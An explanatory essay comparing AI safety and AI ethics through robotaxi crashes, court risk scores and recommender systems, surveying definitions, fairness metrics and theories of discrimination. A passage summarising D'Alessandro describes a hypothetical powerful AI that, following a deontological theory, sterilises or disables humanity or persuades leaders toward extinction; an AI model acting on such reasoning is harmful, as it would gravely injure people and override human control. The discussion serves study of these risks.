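# AI safety and AI ethics compared: self-driving cars, risk scores and recommendation systems

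## What "safety" and "ethics" mean when applied to AI

People who study failures of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to sort them into two categories. "Safety" covers accidents and other damage, and "ethics" covers unfair treatment, violated rights and similar wrongs. The words also name two fields of research with different histories and vocabularies. People disagree about whether the categories describe two kinds of failure or one. Three systems in everyday use show why: self-driving cars, the risk scores that criminal courts consult, and the software that picks what people see online.

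A self-driving car steers and brakes without a human driver, using cameras, radar and laser range finders to track its surroundings. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes an incident in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a robotaxi, a driverless taxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian anyway and stopped. Its software then lost track of the victim, and the car pulled over, dragging the person underneath. Robotaxi companies argue that their cars are less risky overall than human drivers. Almost anyone would still call this incident a safety failure, meaning a case in which a system causes, or fails to prevent, a harm it should have avoided.

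A risk score is a number estimating how likely a person is to do something, such as being arrested again. Judges in some American courts see one when they decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial inequalities in one such score, COMPAS, and the score's maker disputed the analysis. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) credits that investigation with spurring research on fairness in machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past examples and uses them to predict new cases. If ProPublica's analysis is right, the inequalities are a fairness failure, meaning that a system treats people or groups unequally without adequate justification. This can happen even when the software computes exactly what its designers wanted.

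Harm from a recommender system, software that chooses and ranks what each user sees, is harder to classify as a safety or an ethics problem. Suppose a recommender system shows a teenager more and more upsetting videos because their clicks indicate that such videos keep them watching. Nothing crashes, and perhaps no group fares worse than another, but the teenager sleeps badly and the software has exploited a weakness to hold their attention. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) groups media recommendation with advertising and spam filters as "data products", and holds that failures in such products are typically not safety issues because they cause no immediate and severe harm to people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) does include manipulation and threats to human autonomy among its risks, though it covers general-purpose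 AI rather than video feeds.

### Properties and research fields

Some of the confusion comes from using "safe" in two senses, one of which describes a particular system. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, treats safety in this sense as a matter of degree. An AI agent is safer the more robust it is against harmful malfunctions in the settings its makers intend or can foresee. Attacks from outside fall under security. Baum also grades ethical behaviour by degree, according to how much of what the agent does fits a specified moral standard. The result can depend on the standard chosen. A utilitarian, who looks at total welfare, may approve of a self-driving car's behaviour that a contractualist rejects, because the contractualist asks whether each person affected could reasonably object.

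"AI safety" and "AI ethics" are also the names of two research communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety community to philosophers who feared that a machine far more intelligent than people would escape human control, and its technical programme to the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The ethics community grew out of social science, critical theory and applied ethics, and studies how systems already in use reproduce old injustices. Both want AI to be "aligned" with human values, which safety researchers treat as a problem of control and ethics researchers as a problem of justice. The two communities seldom engage with each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) classed 95.4% of 3,555 papers as disengaged from the tensions between the fields.

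The research fields of AI safety and AI ethics do not correspond exactly to safety and ethics as properties of a system. Andrus and colleagues distinguish three areas of research by the danger each addresses: extinction for AI safety, inequity for fair machine learning, and accidents for the study of robots and vehicles that work among people. So the engineers who try to stop a car from hitting someone mostly belong to neither the AI safety nor the AI ethics community. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted 69,290 conference papers and put work on the robustness of narrow or already deployed models in a separate class from AI safety. A paper on detecting pedestrians in the rain would probably belong in that separate class, even though hitting a pedestrian is a clear safety failure.

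### Three senses of "AI safety"

Even as the name of a field, "AI safety" has at least three meanings. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, set them out in order to defend one. Some researchers treat the field as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that keeps bridges and aircraft from failing. This fits the aim that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set itself, which was to prevent accidents: unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Others confine the field to catastrophe from very capable future systems, up to human extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves hold that a research project belongs to AI safety just in case it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, of whatever kind, which brings in bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. The choice matters for the three cases:

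| Sense of "AI safety" | Robotaxi drags a pedestrian | Risk score rates one racial group too harshly | Recommender feeds a teenager's anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing accidents | Inside | Inside only if the cause is a mistake in the design or the data | Outside, if the software works as its makers intended |
| Preventing any harm | Inside | Inside | Inside, if the teenager is worse off |
| Preventing catastrophe | Outside | Outside | Outside, unless the effect grows large enough to threaten, say, democratic government |

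Many arguments about safety and ethics switch between different meanings of the terms. Someone who denies that bias is a safety problem may mean only that it will not end civilisation, while a listener takes the remark to mean that bias hurts nobody. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that researchers would mostly agree, if asked, that AI safety is about preventing harm, but that in practice many of them apply the label only to catastrophic risks. Official usage has also changed. The first International AI Safety Report, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but for the 2026 edition Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capability and left those subjects out.

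The term "AI ethics" is also loose. Silva defines it as research on the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, decisions nobody is accountable for, and unjust burdens on some people. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes a field organized around principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy, sustainability and accountability. Silva defines ethics in terms of harm, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini define safety, so the two fields overlap almost by definition. If ethics is defined by principles instead, a system could fall short of them without harming anyone.

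### Harm, risk and error

Harm ordinarily means a setback to someone's interests, such as the dragged pedestrian's injuries or the weeks a defendant spends in jail because of a wrong score. Safety engineers use the word more narrowly, for an unwanted outcome whose severity passes a set threshold. Definitions can differ in the threshold and in which kinds of damage count. Koopman and Widen compare two industry standards. ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles in general, defines harm as physical injury to people. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, uses the term "loss" and includes damage to property, animals and the environment. The ISO definition would not count a defendant's wrongful jailing as harm if it were applied to risk scores in court.

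Risk is the expected cost of harmful outcomes, that is, each cost weighted by its probability:

risk = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

where p is the probability of an outcome and c its cost. Suppose that a turn across traffic has one chance in a million of a collision with a cost of 2,000,000 units, and no other bad outcome. Its risk is 2 units.

Machine learning uses the word "risk" in a related way, to mean a model's expected loss. A model h takes in data X (such as what a car's sensors record) and predicts some fact Y (such as whether the shape ahead is a person). Its risk is R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)], where L is the loss on each prediction. Developers train the model to minimize its average loss over past examples, as a stand-in for the true expected loss. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that L normally measures only how far the prediction is from the truth. If L merely counts mistakes, taking a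 pedestrian for a signpost counts the same as taking a signpost for a pedestrian.

Epistemic uncertainty means not knowing the probabilities because we lack knowledge that we could in principle obtain. In Koopman and Widen's example, a self-driving car's software may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person if the training data contain too few people in yellow clothes, and nobody can say beforehand how often this will happen. Some decision theorists would assign a probability to this too. Varshney and Alemzadeh distinguish risk from uncertainty and define safety as the reduction of both.

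All such systems make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a false alarm, as when a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, or a score marks a defendant as high-risk who then stays out of trouble. A false negative is a miss, as when a car fails to detect a pedestrian, or a defendant with a low score is soon arrested again. Making a system more sensitive generally reduces misses but increases false alarms, and this affects who is harmed. In court, a false alarm harms the defendant, while a miss may harm a future victim.

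The base rate is the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs. If police rearrest 30 of every 100 people a court releases, the base rate of rearrest is 30%. This is a rate of arrests, which is not the same as a rate of crimes.

### What safety engineers do, and what ethics asks besides

Harding and Kirk-Giannini outline three steps in safety engineering: finding the hazards, estimating how likely each one is, and reducing the total risk. For a car, a hazard might be moving off with someone underneath. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises, and whether anyone could still control the vehicle, which is hard to judge when there is no driver. The rating determines how much they must do about the hazard.

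Varshney and Alemzadeh take over four ways of reducing risk from older branches of engineering and adapt them to machine learning:

- Inherently safe design removes the hazard, as when an airship's builders do without hydrogen. In machine learning it can mean a model simple enough for people to read. In a project to predict which IBM employees would resign, readable rules exposed a pattern that came only from contracts signed after a takeover and would not hold in future.
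- Safety reserves are margins, like building a beam to carry more than its expected load. The counterpart is to choose the model that does least badly in the worst of the conditions it might plausibly meet.
- Safe fail means that a system remains safe when it fails, as an electrical fuse does. A model can decline to predict and hand the case to a person, which is how the IBM project dealt with an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion and resembled nobody else in the data.
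- Procedural safeguards lie outside the machine: audits, training, warnings, the publication of data.

None of these is foolproof. Pulling over is a standard safe-fail measure for a robotaxi, but in the dragging incident the car carried the pedestrian along the road as it pulled over.

Engineers do not aim for zero risk either. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) warns that a law written with absolute safety in mind could keep automated cars off the road altogether. Engineers usually aim for the absence of "unreasonable" risk, which ISO 26262 defines by reference to society's moral concepts. The technical definition therefore includes an ethical term, though how much that term affects judgments of safety is a separate question.

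Ethics requires more than low risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define safety broadly, but their definition still excludes questions about power and legitimacy, transparency as a value in itself, and justice for people whom a system has already harmed. Even if a risk score never erred, a defendant could still ask what gives a company's formula a legitimate role in decisions about their liberty, and how to challenge it. Pedestrians near a robotaxi trial never consented to take part, even if the trial goes well, and a city that has reduced its total road risk still has to justify who bears the remaining risk. The moral choice is also not always the most cautious one. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a robot on a bridge that can rescue a drowning person only at the risk of pushing someone else off, and suggests that morality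 may well demand the rescue.

### Four views

There are four main views of how safety and ethics are related:

- The separate-properties view is that being safe and being ethical are different properties, each possible without the other.
- The broad-safety view is that preventing any harm from AI, including harm from discrimination, is part of AI safety.
- The safety-within-ethics view is that avoiding harm is one ethical requirement among several, so that safety is a part of ethics.
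- On the remaining view, which draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, safety failures and ethical failures are both failures to be beneficial, that is, to act in ways that can be expected to achieve people's objectives and not merely the machine's own.

They disagree about whether unfair treatment is itself a harm, even to someone who loses nothing else by it. They also disagree about whether engineers can decide how much risk is too much without making a moral judgement, and whether a machine that works exactly as its owner intended can count as unsafe. The appeal to benefit is also difficult because people's objectives conflict. For example, the recommender's owner wants the teenager to keep watching, but the teenager, on reflection, may not want to.

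## The view that safety and ethics are separate properties

On the separate-properties view, one event can be both a safety failure and a fairness failure, much as a bridge can be both weak and ugly. These are different faults, and correcting one may not correct the other. Four arguments for the view concern what people disagree about, whether a complaint depends on comparison with others, whether every wrong does harm, and how a very capable AI system might behave if it followed moral rules.

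### Means and ends

Nearly everyone agrees that a car should not hit pedestrians. When a robotaxi hits one, the company, the passengers and the victim all wanted a different result, so they can treat the failure as one of means, such as a sensor missing the person or the software misjudging where they were walking. With a court's risk score, two people could see every score, arrest record and line of code and still disagree about whether the score is fair. One wants a given score to mean the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race, while the other wants the same rate of false alarms for each race. An engineer can try to build to either specification but cannot find out by testing which one is right, so any failure here lies in the choice of goal.

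Harding and Kirk-Giannini lend this argument some support, although they count bias as a safety matter. They note that safety researchers typically ask how to prevent some outcome, and assume that it is harmful and that they can measure whether it has happened. Work that challenges those assumptions often falls outside AI safety. They add that the dispute over whether anyone can measure fairness affects whether work on fairness could ever count as harm reduction.

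Some people who fear catastrophe from AI reason in a similar way. *Aligned to whom?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises world leaders to decide first whether to rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and only later what to do with a safe one. People can agree that they do not want to die even if they disagree about whose values the machine should serve.

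People who agree that self-driving cars should not run over pedestrians still disagree about how much risk is acceptable in exchange for quicker or cheaper travel, since any car that moves carries some risk. Baum leaves open what makes a system "sufficiently" safe, because the answer depends on the context. John Havens of the engineering association IEEE told the Future of Life Institute that he could not think who would deny that AI should be safe and secure, but he allowed that two people might not agree on what those words mean.

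Fairness also has easy cases. Hardly anyone would defend a risk score that added points because a defendant was Black. If typing errors had inflated the scores of defendants from one district, people with different ideas of fairness could agree on the correction, so the failure would be one of means rather than ends.

A more basic difficulty is that agreement is a fact about people's opinions, which can change while the system stays the same. Biased scores would not become safety failures if everyone adopted one definition of fairness, and hitting a jaywalker would still be a safety failure if the public disagreed about how much protection jaywalkers deserve. The argument works better as advice about who should do which job. Engineers can work on preventing an outcome that everybody rejects, but they have no special authority to decide what a court owes to defendants.

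### Comparative and non-comparative wrongs

Complaints about injury and complaints about unfairness may also differ in form. *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, a reply to the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, defines an injustice as comparative if whether someone has suffered it depends on how others fared or would have fared, and as non-comparative if it does not. Suppose two people played identical parts in a crime and the judge may choose any sentence from five to ten years. Giving one five years and the other ten is a comparative injustice, though either sentence would have been lawful by itself. If the law entitles a third defendant to five years and the judge imposes seven, that defendant has suffered a non-comparative injustice, whatever happened to anyone else.

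Injury by a car seems to belong with the third defendant. A pedestrian with a broken leg need not ask how other pedestrians fared. Unfairness often resembles the unequal sentences, and an invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Two systems for automatic braking protect two groups of pedestrians, who each cross the road a million times a year in front of the cars:

| Injuries per million crossings | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap between groups |
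|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| System B | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Two groups of pedestrians cross the road equally often. System A injures 20 people a year, 10 in each group. System B injures 8 people a year, with 2 in group 1 and 6 in group 2. B is safer for each group, so it would still be safer overall if the groups' shares of crossings changed. But only B treats the groups unequally, since a member of group 2 runs three times the risk of a member of group 1.

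The gap can open even if group 2's risk stays the same. Suppose that the cars used to injure 6 per million in both groups, and an update then cut group 1's figure to 2. Nobody in group 2 is in more danger, but they now have something to complain about. The makers could remove the complaint by cancelling the update, which would injure four more people a year and protect nobody. Levelling down can remove a comparative injustice, as when a judge lengthens the shorter of two prison sentences, but it cannot make a car safer.

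One objection is that unequal treatment is a fairness failure only if it lacks adequate justification. If the makers of system B could have reduced group 2's rate to 2 as well, four of that group's six injuries were avoidable, and its members can complain about their safety without mentioning group 1. If the makers could not have done so, perhaps the gap is justified. Either way, the comparison with group 1 seems unnecessary.

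Imagine a system C that costs the same as B and injures 4 per million in each group. B and C both injure 8 people a year, so their total risk is the same if all the injuries are equally bad. Someone who cares about equality still has a reason to prefer C, which the sum of expected harm does not include. Comparative rights also do not always permit levelling down. *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice* gives the example of American laws on equal pay and age discrimination, under which an employer must treat the worse-off worker better.

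Another objection is that some unfairness is not comparative. Hellman's *Two Concepts of Discrimination* describes a struggle in American constitutional law between people who see discrimination as a failure to treat people as equals and people who see it as a failure to give each individual the treatment they are entitled to. Hellman places the right to define one's own gender identity under the second, non-comparative view. The reply is that this right is comparative too, because a gender role already draws a line between men and women. Another example is an imaginary tax office that makes Black people file on 1 April and white people on 15 April, then swaps the dates every year. On this reply, the scheme is troubling because of a history of inequality, even though neither race loses by it.

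Risk scores may give a clearer example of a non-comparative wrong, meaning one that does not depend on how other people are treated. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, parental neglect, domestic violence and the criminality of friends or relatives can all raise a person's score, so the software may treat people as predestined to offend because of things they could not influence. Each defendant could object to this even if the court treated all defendants equally.

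The comparative argument therefore separates safety from equality more convincingly than it separates safety from ethics, because much of ethics does not depend on comparing how people are treated. Jailing an innocent person or carelessly running over a pedestrian is wrong however the jailer or driver treats everyone else.

### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

If discrimination can wrong people without harming them, then preventing harm will not prevent all unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry tests this with a case in which an employer fires a woman because he dislikes women. She believes his story that her work was poor, and soon finds a better-paid job. Neither she nor anyone else ever learns of his motive, and the firing does not worsen the position of women in general. Many people still think that he wronged her, and philosophers explain the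 wrong in different ways.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has defended the harm-based account, which holds that when discrimination is bad, it is bad because it makes people worse off. The harm can build up over many small acts, and it matters more when it falls on people who are already badly off and do not deserve to be. This explains why discrimination against a poor minority usually seems worse than discrimination against the rich, but the account has trouble with the case of the fired woman.

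Benjamin Eidelson argues that this kind of discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. Respecting people as equals means treating their interests as reasons and giving those interests the same weight as anyone else's, unless there is good reason not to. The employer treats the woman's sex as a reason to discount her interests, which it is not. Earlier versions of this account held that the wrong lay in falsely believing that some people have lower moral status. On Eidelson's version, an employer who sincerely believes in equality but ignores it when deciding whom to fire is also disrespectful, and perhaps more so.

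Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which happens when someone with power over them treats them in a way that marks them as inferior. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) stresses that, on Hellman's account, whether an act demeans depends on what it means in a society with a particular history, not on how the victim feels. Firing someone because of her sex carries a message that firing her for the number of syllables in her surname does not. Reinhardt, in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, applies the account to algorithms, partly because people may not know that an algorithm has sorted them.

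The accounts differ on a biased score that changes no decision. Suppose a county's software adds two points to the score of every Black defendant. The judges never open the file, they release the same people they would have released without it, and no defendant finds out.

On the harm-based account, the extra points wrong nobody because they leave nobody worse off. Buying the software might still be wrong, since a judge could start reading the scores next year, but that is a worry about risk that any safety engineer would share. On Eidelson's account, the answer depends on the people who wrote and bought the software. They have already shown disrespect if they cared less about the liberty of Black defendants than about that of white ones, but not if they checked the data carefully, gave everyone's interests due weight and still missed a mistake. On Hellman's account, the programmers' motives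 matter less. A court has power over defendants, and an official record that marks Black people as more dangerous because they are Black repeats an old insult, so there is a good case that it demeans them even if they never hear of it.

If Eidelson or Hellman is right, the county may have a fairness failure without a safety failure. Slavny and Parr (2015) side with the deliberative approach in *Harmless discrimination*, arguing that a satisfactory account of discrimination cannot focus on outcomes and should instead examine the reasons that move, or fail to move, the discriminator.

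Defenders of the harm-based account have several answers:

- They can deny that the harmless act is wrong. Perhaps the employer's motive reveals a bad character, and people mistake their dislike of him for a judgement on the firing. *No Disrespect* uses this explanation against the disrespect account.
- They can defend a general rule against discrimination, on the ground that following it in every case does less harm than letting people decide for themselves when discrimination is harmless. The employer then breaks a good rule, though he happens to hurt nobody.
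- They can widen the idea of harm. If people have an interest in others treating them as equals, the employer sets back that interest, and so does the county.

The last answer matters most here because harm ordinarily means a setback to someone's interests. This answer would count the extra points as harmful and, on a broad view of safety, as a safety problem too. But it risks making "discrimination is wrong because it harms" true by stretching the word "harm", and nobody would use this wider sense to set an airbag's specifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry reports the complaint that the wider category looks ad hoc.

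Accounts of disrespect are hard to apply when software discriminates. A score has no motives and does not weigh anyone's interests, so one can only examine the people involved with it, who may be many and may have meant well. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) concludes that explanations based on mental states carry over badly from human decisions to algorithms, and suggests that broader norms of equality might work better. A demeaning score that no one reads also raises a doubt about Hellman's account. Critics of such accounts compare it to a tourist who doesn't know the language and innocently uses a slur that hurts nobody, where it is hard to say what the tourist has done wrong.

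The unused score also may not discriminate against anyone. On a common definition, to discriminate is to disadvantage someone because of a trait, and the defendants have suffered no obvious disadvantage. One reply is that being exposed to a risk of bad treatment is itself a disadvantage.

In *Wrongful Discrimination* (2025), Lippert-Rasmussen finds that harm, disrespect and unequal social relations each explain some standard cases but do less well with algorithms, and that the prospects for any single-factor account are bleak. Eidelson's own writing on algorithms goes beyond disrespect. One objection he sets out in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021) is to the effects of predictive models, which may sustain patterns that undermine people's equality of status.

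If discrimination can be wrong for more than one reason, some of it may be wrong without harming anyone, which gives the separate-properties view some support. That support matters less in practice. *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (2023) holds that researchers who design fairness into machine learning are trying to resolve the kind of unfairness that the harm-based account explains. For example, a risk score that helps keep people in jail harms them, even if it is also wrong for other reasons.

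### Moral but unsafe, safe but immoral

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro (2024) argues that safety and ethics are separate properties of advanced AI, by which he means systems capable enough to take over important decisions and, in the worst case, to wipe people out. Many researchers hope that such systems would be safe if they followed good moral principles, but D'Alessandro argues that this hope confuses the two properties.

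He counts a system as morally aligned only if it has rules that can assess almost any action open to it, those rules largely steer its behaviour, and they have a good claim to be moral, for instance because they come from a plausible moral theory. A system is safe if it does not "unduly" harm or endanger people. He gives an example of each property without the other. An abusive, lying chatbot that can talk only to a few researchers, who know not to mind its insults, is immoral but quite safe. A system that aims at the greatest total good, and finds that it could increase that good by sacrificing many human test subjects, may be following its moral theory perfectly but is not safe.

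A sceptic might answer that if the system really is moral, the deaths are justified, and it makes no sense to call justified acts unsafe. D’Alessandro has three replies:

1. A plausible moral theory may be false, so a system can follow one and still do wrong.
2. Even a true moral theory may not settle what ought to happen all things considered, since people also have reasons of prudence, among others.
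3. Nobody could be sure enough that the theory was true, that training had instilled it, and that the system was applying it correctly. If a machine threatens humanity with extinction, people have at least as much reason to doubt its morals as their own.

Next he argues that safety should take priority when the two properties conflict. His first reason is that people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction. People may also have good non-moral reasons to want humanity to continue. There may be no moral truths for a machine to follow, whereas people certainly have prudential reasons to protect their future. Finally, he draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined wise and benevolent aliens concluding that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought humans would be right to resist, out of something like loyalty to their own kind.

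Most of the paper tests the argument on deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions rather than on producing the best results. Many versions forbid harming people even for a greater good, which makes deontology look like the safest choice. D'Alessandro shows how this caution could become dangerous. Suppose that harming is wrong unless the benefits are vastly greater. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure, and in a typical life the pleasures do not vastly exceed the pains, so having children is wrong. Now suppose that a powerful AI system accepts this and expects people to use it to create 10²³ or more future beings. To avoid taking part in such a great wrong, it might sterilise or disable the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now, or persuade their leaders that humanity should die out.

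Another version of deontology denies that more deaths are worse than fewer, and some of its supporters would use a weighted coin toss to decide whether to save a few people or many. A system that followed this rule would choose human extinction over the loss of half the population one time in three.

Adding a rule such as "never kill people" does not solve the problem. Almost every action carries a tiny chance of killing somebody, so an absolute ban would leave the system unable to act. A ban on actions above a set level of risk gives no guidance when every option exceeds that level, and the system must still rank a thousand deaths as better than extinction.

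The weak point in this view is the word "unduly". D'Alessandro needs it because a system forced to choose among harmful options can still be safe if it picks the least harmful one. He leaves the word's meaning for engineers, regulators and ethicists to work out, and avoids the question by considering only harms so extreme that everyone would call them undue. For smaller harms, deciding what is undue looks like a moral judgement, in which case safety is not independent of ethics. His case for putting safety first is also partly moral, because loyalty to humanity, as Williams describes it, is an ethical demand.

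Baum also argues that a system can be safe without being ethical. He imagines a system built to find and exploit weak points in critical infrastructure, which terrorists use to disrupt essential services. Because it works as intended, it never malfunctions, so by his definition it is perfectly safe, though deeply unethical. By D'Alessandro's definition it is unsafe because it endangers people. Baum does not think the reverse case, an ethical but unsafe machine, will arise in practice. He describes a household robot that shoves a bystander, at the risk of breaking a rib, to save a child from a bus, and he does not count such justified harm as a malfunction. D'Alessandro, however, would call a machine unsafe if it sacrificed test subjects for the greater good, however sound its moral theory. They disagree largely because Baum defines safety in terms of malfunction and D'Alessandro defines it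 in terms of undue harm.

D'Alessandro gives safety priority over morality only where the risk of catastrophe is great enough. He allows that it might be right to build a system that would kill five people to perfect a technology of enormous benefit. His claim does not cover self-driving cars or risk scores. Neither could be morally aligned in his sense, because that requires rules for judging almost any action the system might take, which neither has. A county choosing between a more accurate risk score and a more equal one also does not face a choice between morality and survival.

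## The views that one category contains the other

People who hold the broad-safety view count preventing bias as part of AI safety, because a biased risk score that keeps someone in jail harms that person, much as a careless driver harms a pedestrian. People who hold the safety-within-ethics view argue that everyone has a moral duty not to run people over, so a company that knowingly sells a car with bad brakes has failed ethically.

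### Safety as low risk and low uncertainty

Varshney and Alemzadeh set out to define safety for every use of machine learning, because they found earlier notions either vague or tied to one application. They define safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of knowledge) of outcomes severe enough to count as harms. If no possible outcome is that severe, developers need only minimise the expected loss.

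Ordinary training does little about the unknown part, because the past examples may come from different conditions than those the model will be used in, or include very few cases of some kinds. The error rate can also differ from the average when a model is used on only a few people. Suppose a diagnostic model errs on one patient in 100. A hospital group that uses it on a million patients can expect about 10,000 errors. A village clinic that uses it on 20 patients will probably see none, but it has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one, which would make its error rate 5% or more.

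Self-driving cars fit the definition easily. Nobody can list every outcome of driving, let alone rate how harmful each is, but collisions clearly pass the threshold. Varshney and Alemzadeh discuss a fatal crash in which a car on autopilot failed to brake for a truck. The truck was tall and white, the sky behind it was bright, and the vehicles were at an awkward angle to each other. Each condition is common, but the combination was extremely rare. One remedy is for the software to detect unfamiliar scenes and hand control to a backup system or the driver.

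In parole, as in medical treatment and loan approval, people use predictions to make decisions about other people. Varshney and Alemzadeh hold that bad outcomes in such decisions do real harm, which people feel almost at once. They describe in detail a project to approve loans for solar panels in rural India. The applicant wants a loan regardless of the prediction, the lender wants to lend only to people who will repay, and society wants no discrimination by gender or religion. The usual loss function reflects only the lender's interest. Using applicants' surnames, which strongly indicate caste and religion in that region, made the predictions a couple of percentage points more accurate but the decisions less fair. Dropping the surname does not guarantee fairness, because other details may carry the same information.

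A parole board is in much the same position as the lender. If developers train a score only to predict rearrest, they leave out the prisoner's interest in release and the public's interest in equal treatment.

Varshney and Alemzadeh place media recommendation outside safety. They consider someone who sees an advertisement for a worse-paid job and ends up with a poorer life, but they set this case aside as delayed and hypothetical. They add that companies can test a recommender on millions or billions of clicks, which leaves little uncertainty. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) had already treated prison sentencing as a safety matter, but not the choice of a web portal's top news story.

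Delay is a poor reason for the exclusion, because asbestos is a standard example of a safety hazard even though it kills people decades after they breathe it in. The doubt about whether recommenders cause serious harm at all is a better reason, but new evidence could remove that doubt and bring a recommender under the definition. Varshney and Alemzadeh count many kinds of harm, but only when the harm is severe, immediate and certain enough.

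### A fairness rule inside a definition of safety

Varshney and Alemzadeh bring fairness into safety as a kind of safety factor. An ordinary safety factor is the ratio between the load that would break a beam and the load its designers expect. Theirs compares the expected harm to two groups, one of which is a protected group, defined by a feature such as race or gender:

expected harm to the protected group ÷ expected harm to everyone else ≤ 5/4

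Suppose that the harm is needless detention, and that a court's risk score leads to it for 15% of defendants in the protected group and 10% of the others. The ratio is 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5, so the score fails. The county can pass in two ways:

| | Protected group | Others | Ratio | People needlessly detained, with 1,000 in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.5 (fails) | 250 |
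| County detains more of the others | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.25 (passes) | 270 |
| County detains fewer of the protected group | 0.125 | 0.10 | 1.25 (passes) | 225 |

In the middle row, the county satisfies the rule by needlessly detaining 20 more people, and nobody in the protected group is better off. A developer who minimises total harm while following the rule would choose the last row, but that option might not be available, for instance if the data on the protected group are too poor to support better predictions.

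A builder who raises a beam's safety factor always makes the beam stronger, but a county that improves this ratio may do more harm than before. The rule therefore measures equality, although it appears in a paper on safety. The county could also require that neither group's figure rise. That would rule out the middle row, and the county would have to stop using the score if it could not achieve the figures in the last row.

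The printed formula is also flawed because it adds up the harm in each group without dividing by the group's size. If the protected group were a tenth of the population, its members could face 11 times the risk of everyone else and the ratio would still be below 5/4. The accompanying text refers to the risk to members of each group, so the calculation above uses harm per person.

Varshney had earlier given the same ratio a minimum of 4/5 rather than a maximum of 5/4, which would have let harm to the protected group rise without limit. The figure comes from the four-fifths rule, which American regulators apply to benefits such as job offers. Inverting the fraction doesn't fully turn the rule into one about harms. If an employer hires 10% of white applicants and 5% of Black applicants, comparing job offers gives 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5, which is below 4/5. Comparing rejections gives 95 ÷ 90, or about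 1.06, which is below 5/4. The same hiring record fails if one counts offers and passes if one counts rejections, and the definition of safety doesn't specify which to count.

### The case for a broad field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broader view, which counts harm of every kind and severity. Their method is "conceptual engineering", which means asking what meaning of a term would serve people best rather than how people already use it. They want a definition of AI safety that explains why the work everyone accepts as AI safety belongs together, and that helps reduce the harm AI does.

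Their explanatory argument is that both of the narrower definitions exclude work that plainly belongs in the field. Most technical research in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods apply to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. If AI safety covered only future catastrophes, researchers would lose sight of this common cause. If it covered only engineering, it would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them.

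They also reject anything broader than harm prevention, because they doubt that a wider collection of projects would have anything in common. But questions about how people ought to build and use AI also have something in common, and are usually called AI ethics. The explanatory argument works against narrower definitions of safety, but it gives no reason to think that safety is the most useful large category.

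Their practical argument compares three imaginary research communities. In the first, funders choose projects and officials choose expert advisers purely by how much each choice is likely to reduce harm. In the second, they consider only future catastrophes, and in the third, only engineering. The second and third communities would overlook some good ways of reducing harm. If two teams in the second community ran similar experiments on an existing model, only the team that linked its results to future systems would get credit for safety work. A company could also talk about preventing a distant disaster while resisting rules for its current products.

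Someone who fears extinction might worry that the broad community would neglect that risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would still come first if it reduced harm the most, but it would not come first automatically. They suspect that it would not turn out to have more merit than other work.

The comparison favours the broad community partly because of how it is set up. People who choose only by expected harm reduction, and estimate it well, cannot do worse than people who choose the same way from a shorter list. But real funders estimate badly, and specialists are useful. Hospitals have separate departments for heart surgeons and cancer researchers, even though both want to keep people alive. Funders would also need a way to weigh a small chance of human extinction against thousands of unfair loan refusals, which the definition doesn't provide.

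Critics of the broad view mostly object to using one term for very different harms. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund calls it absurd to use the same term for risks to civilisation and for how often an image generator draws women in headscarves as car mechanics. These harms do differ enormously in size, but fire safety also covers everything from minor burns to fires that destroy cities, and nobody confuses them. The objection is stronger as a warning about incentives, because an organisation could claim progress on "AI safety" after fixing only the easy problems.

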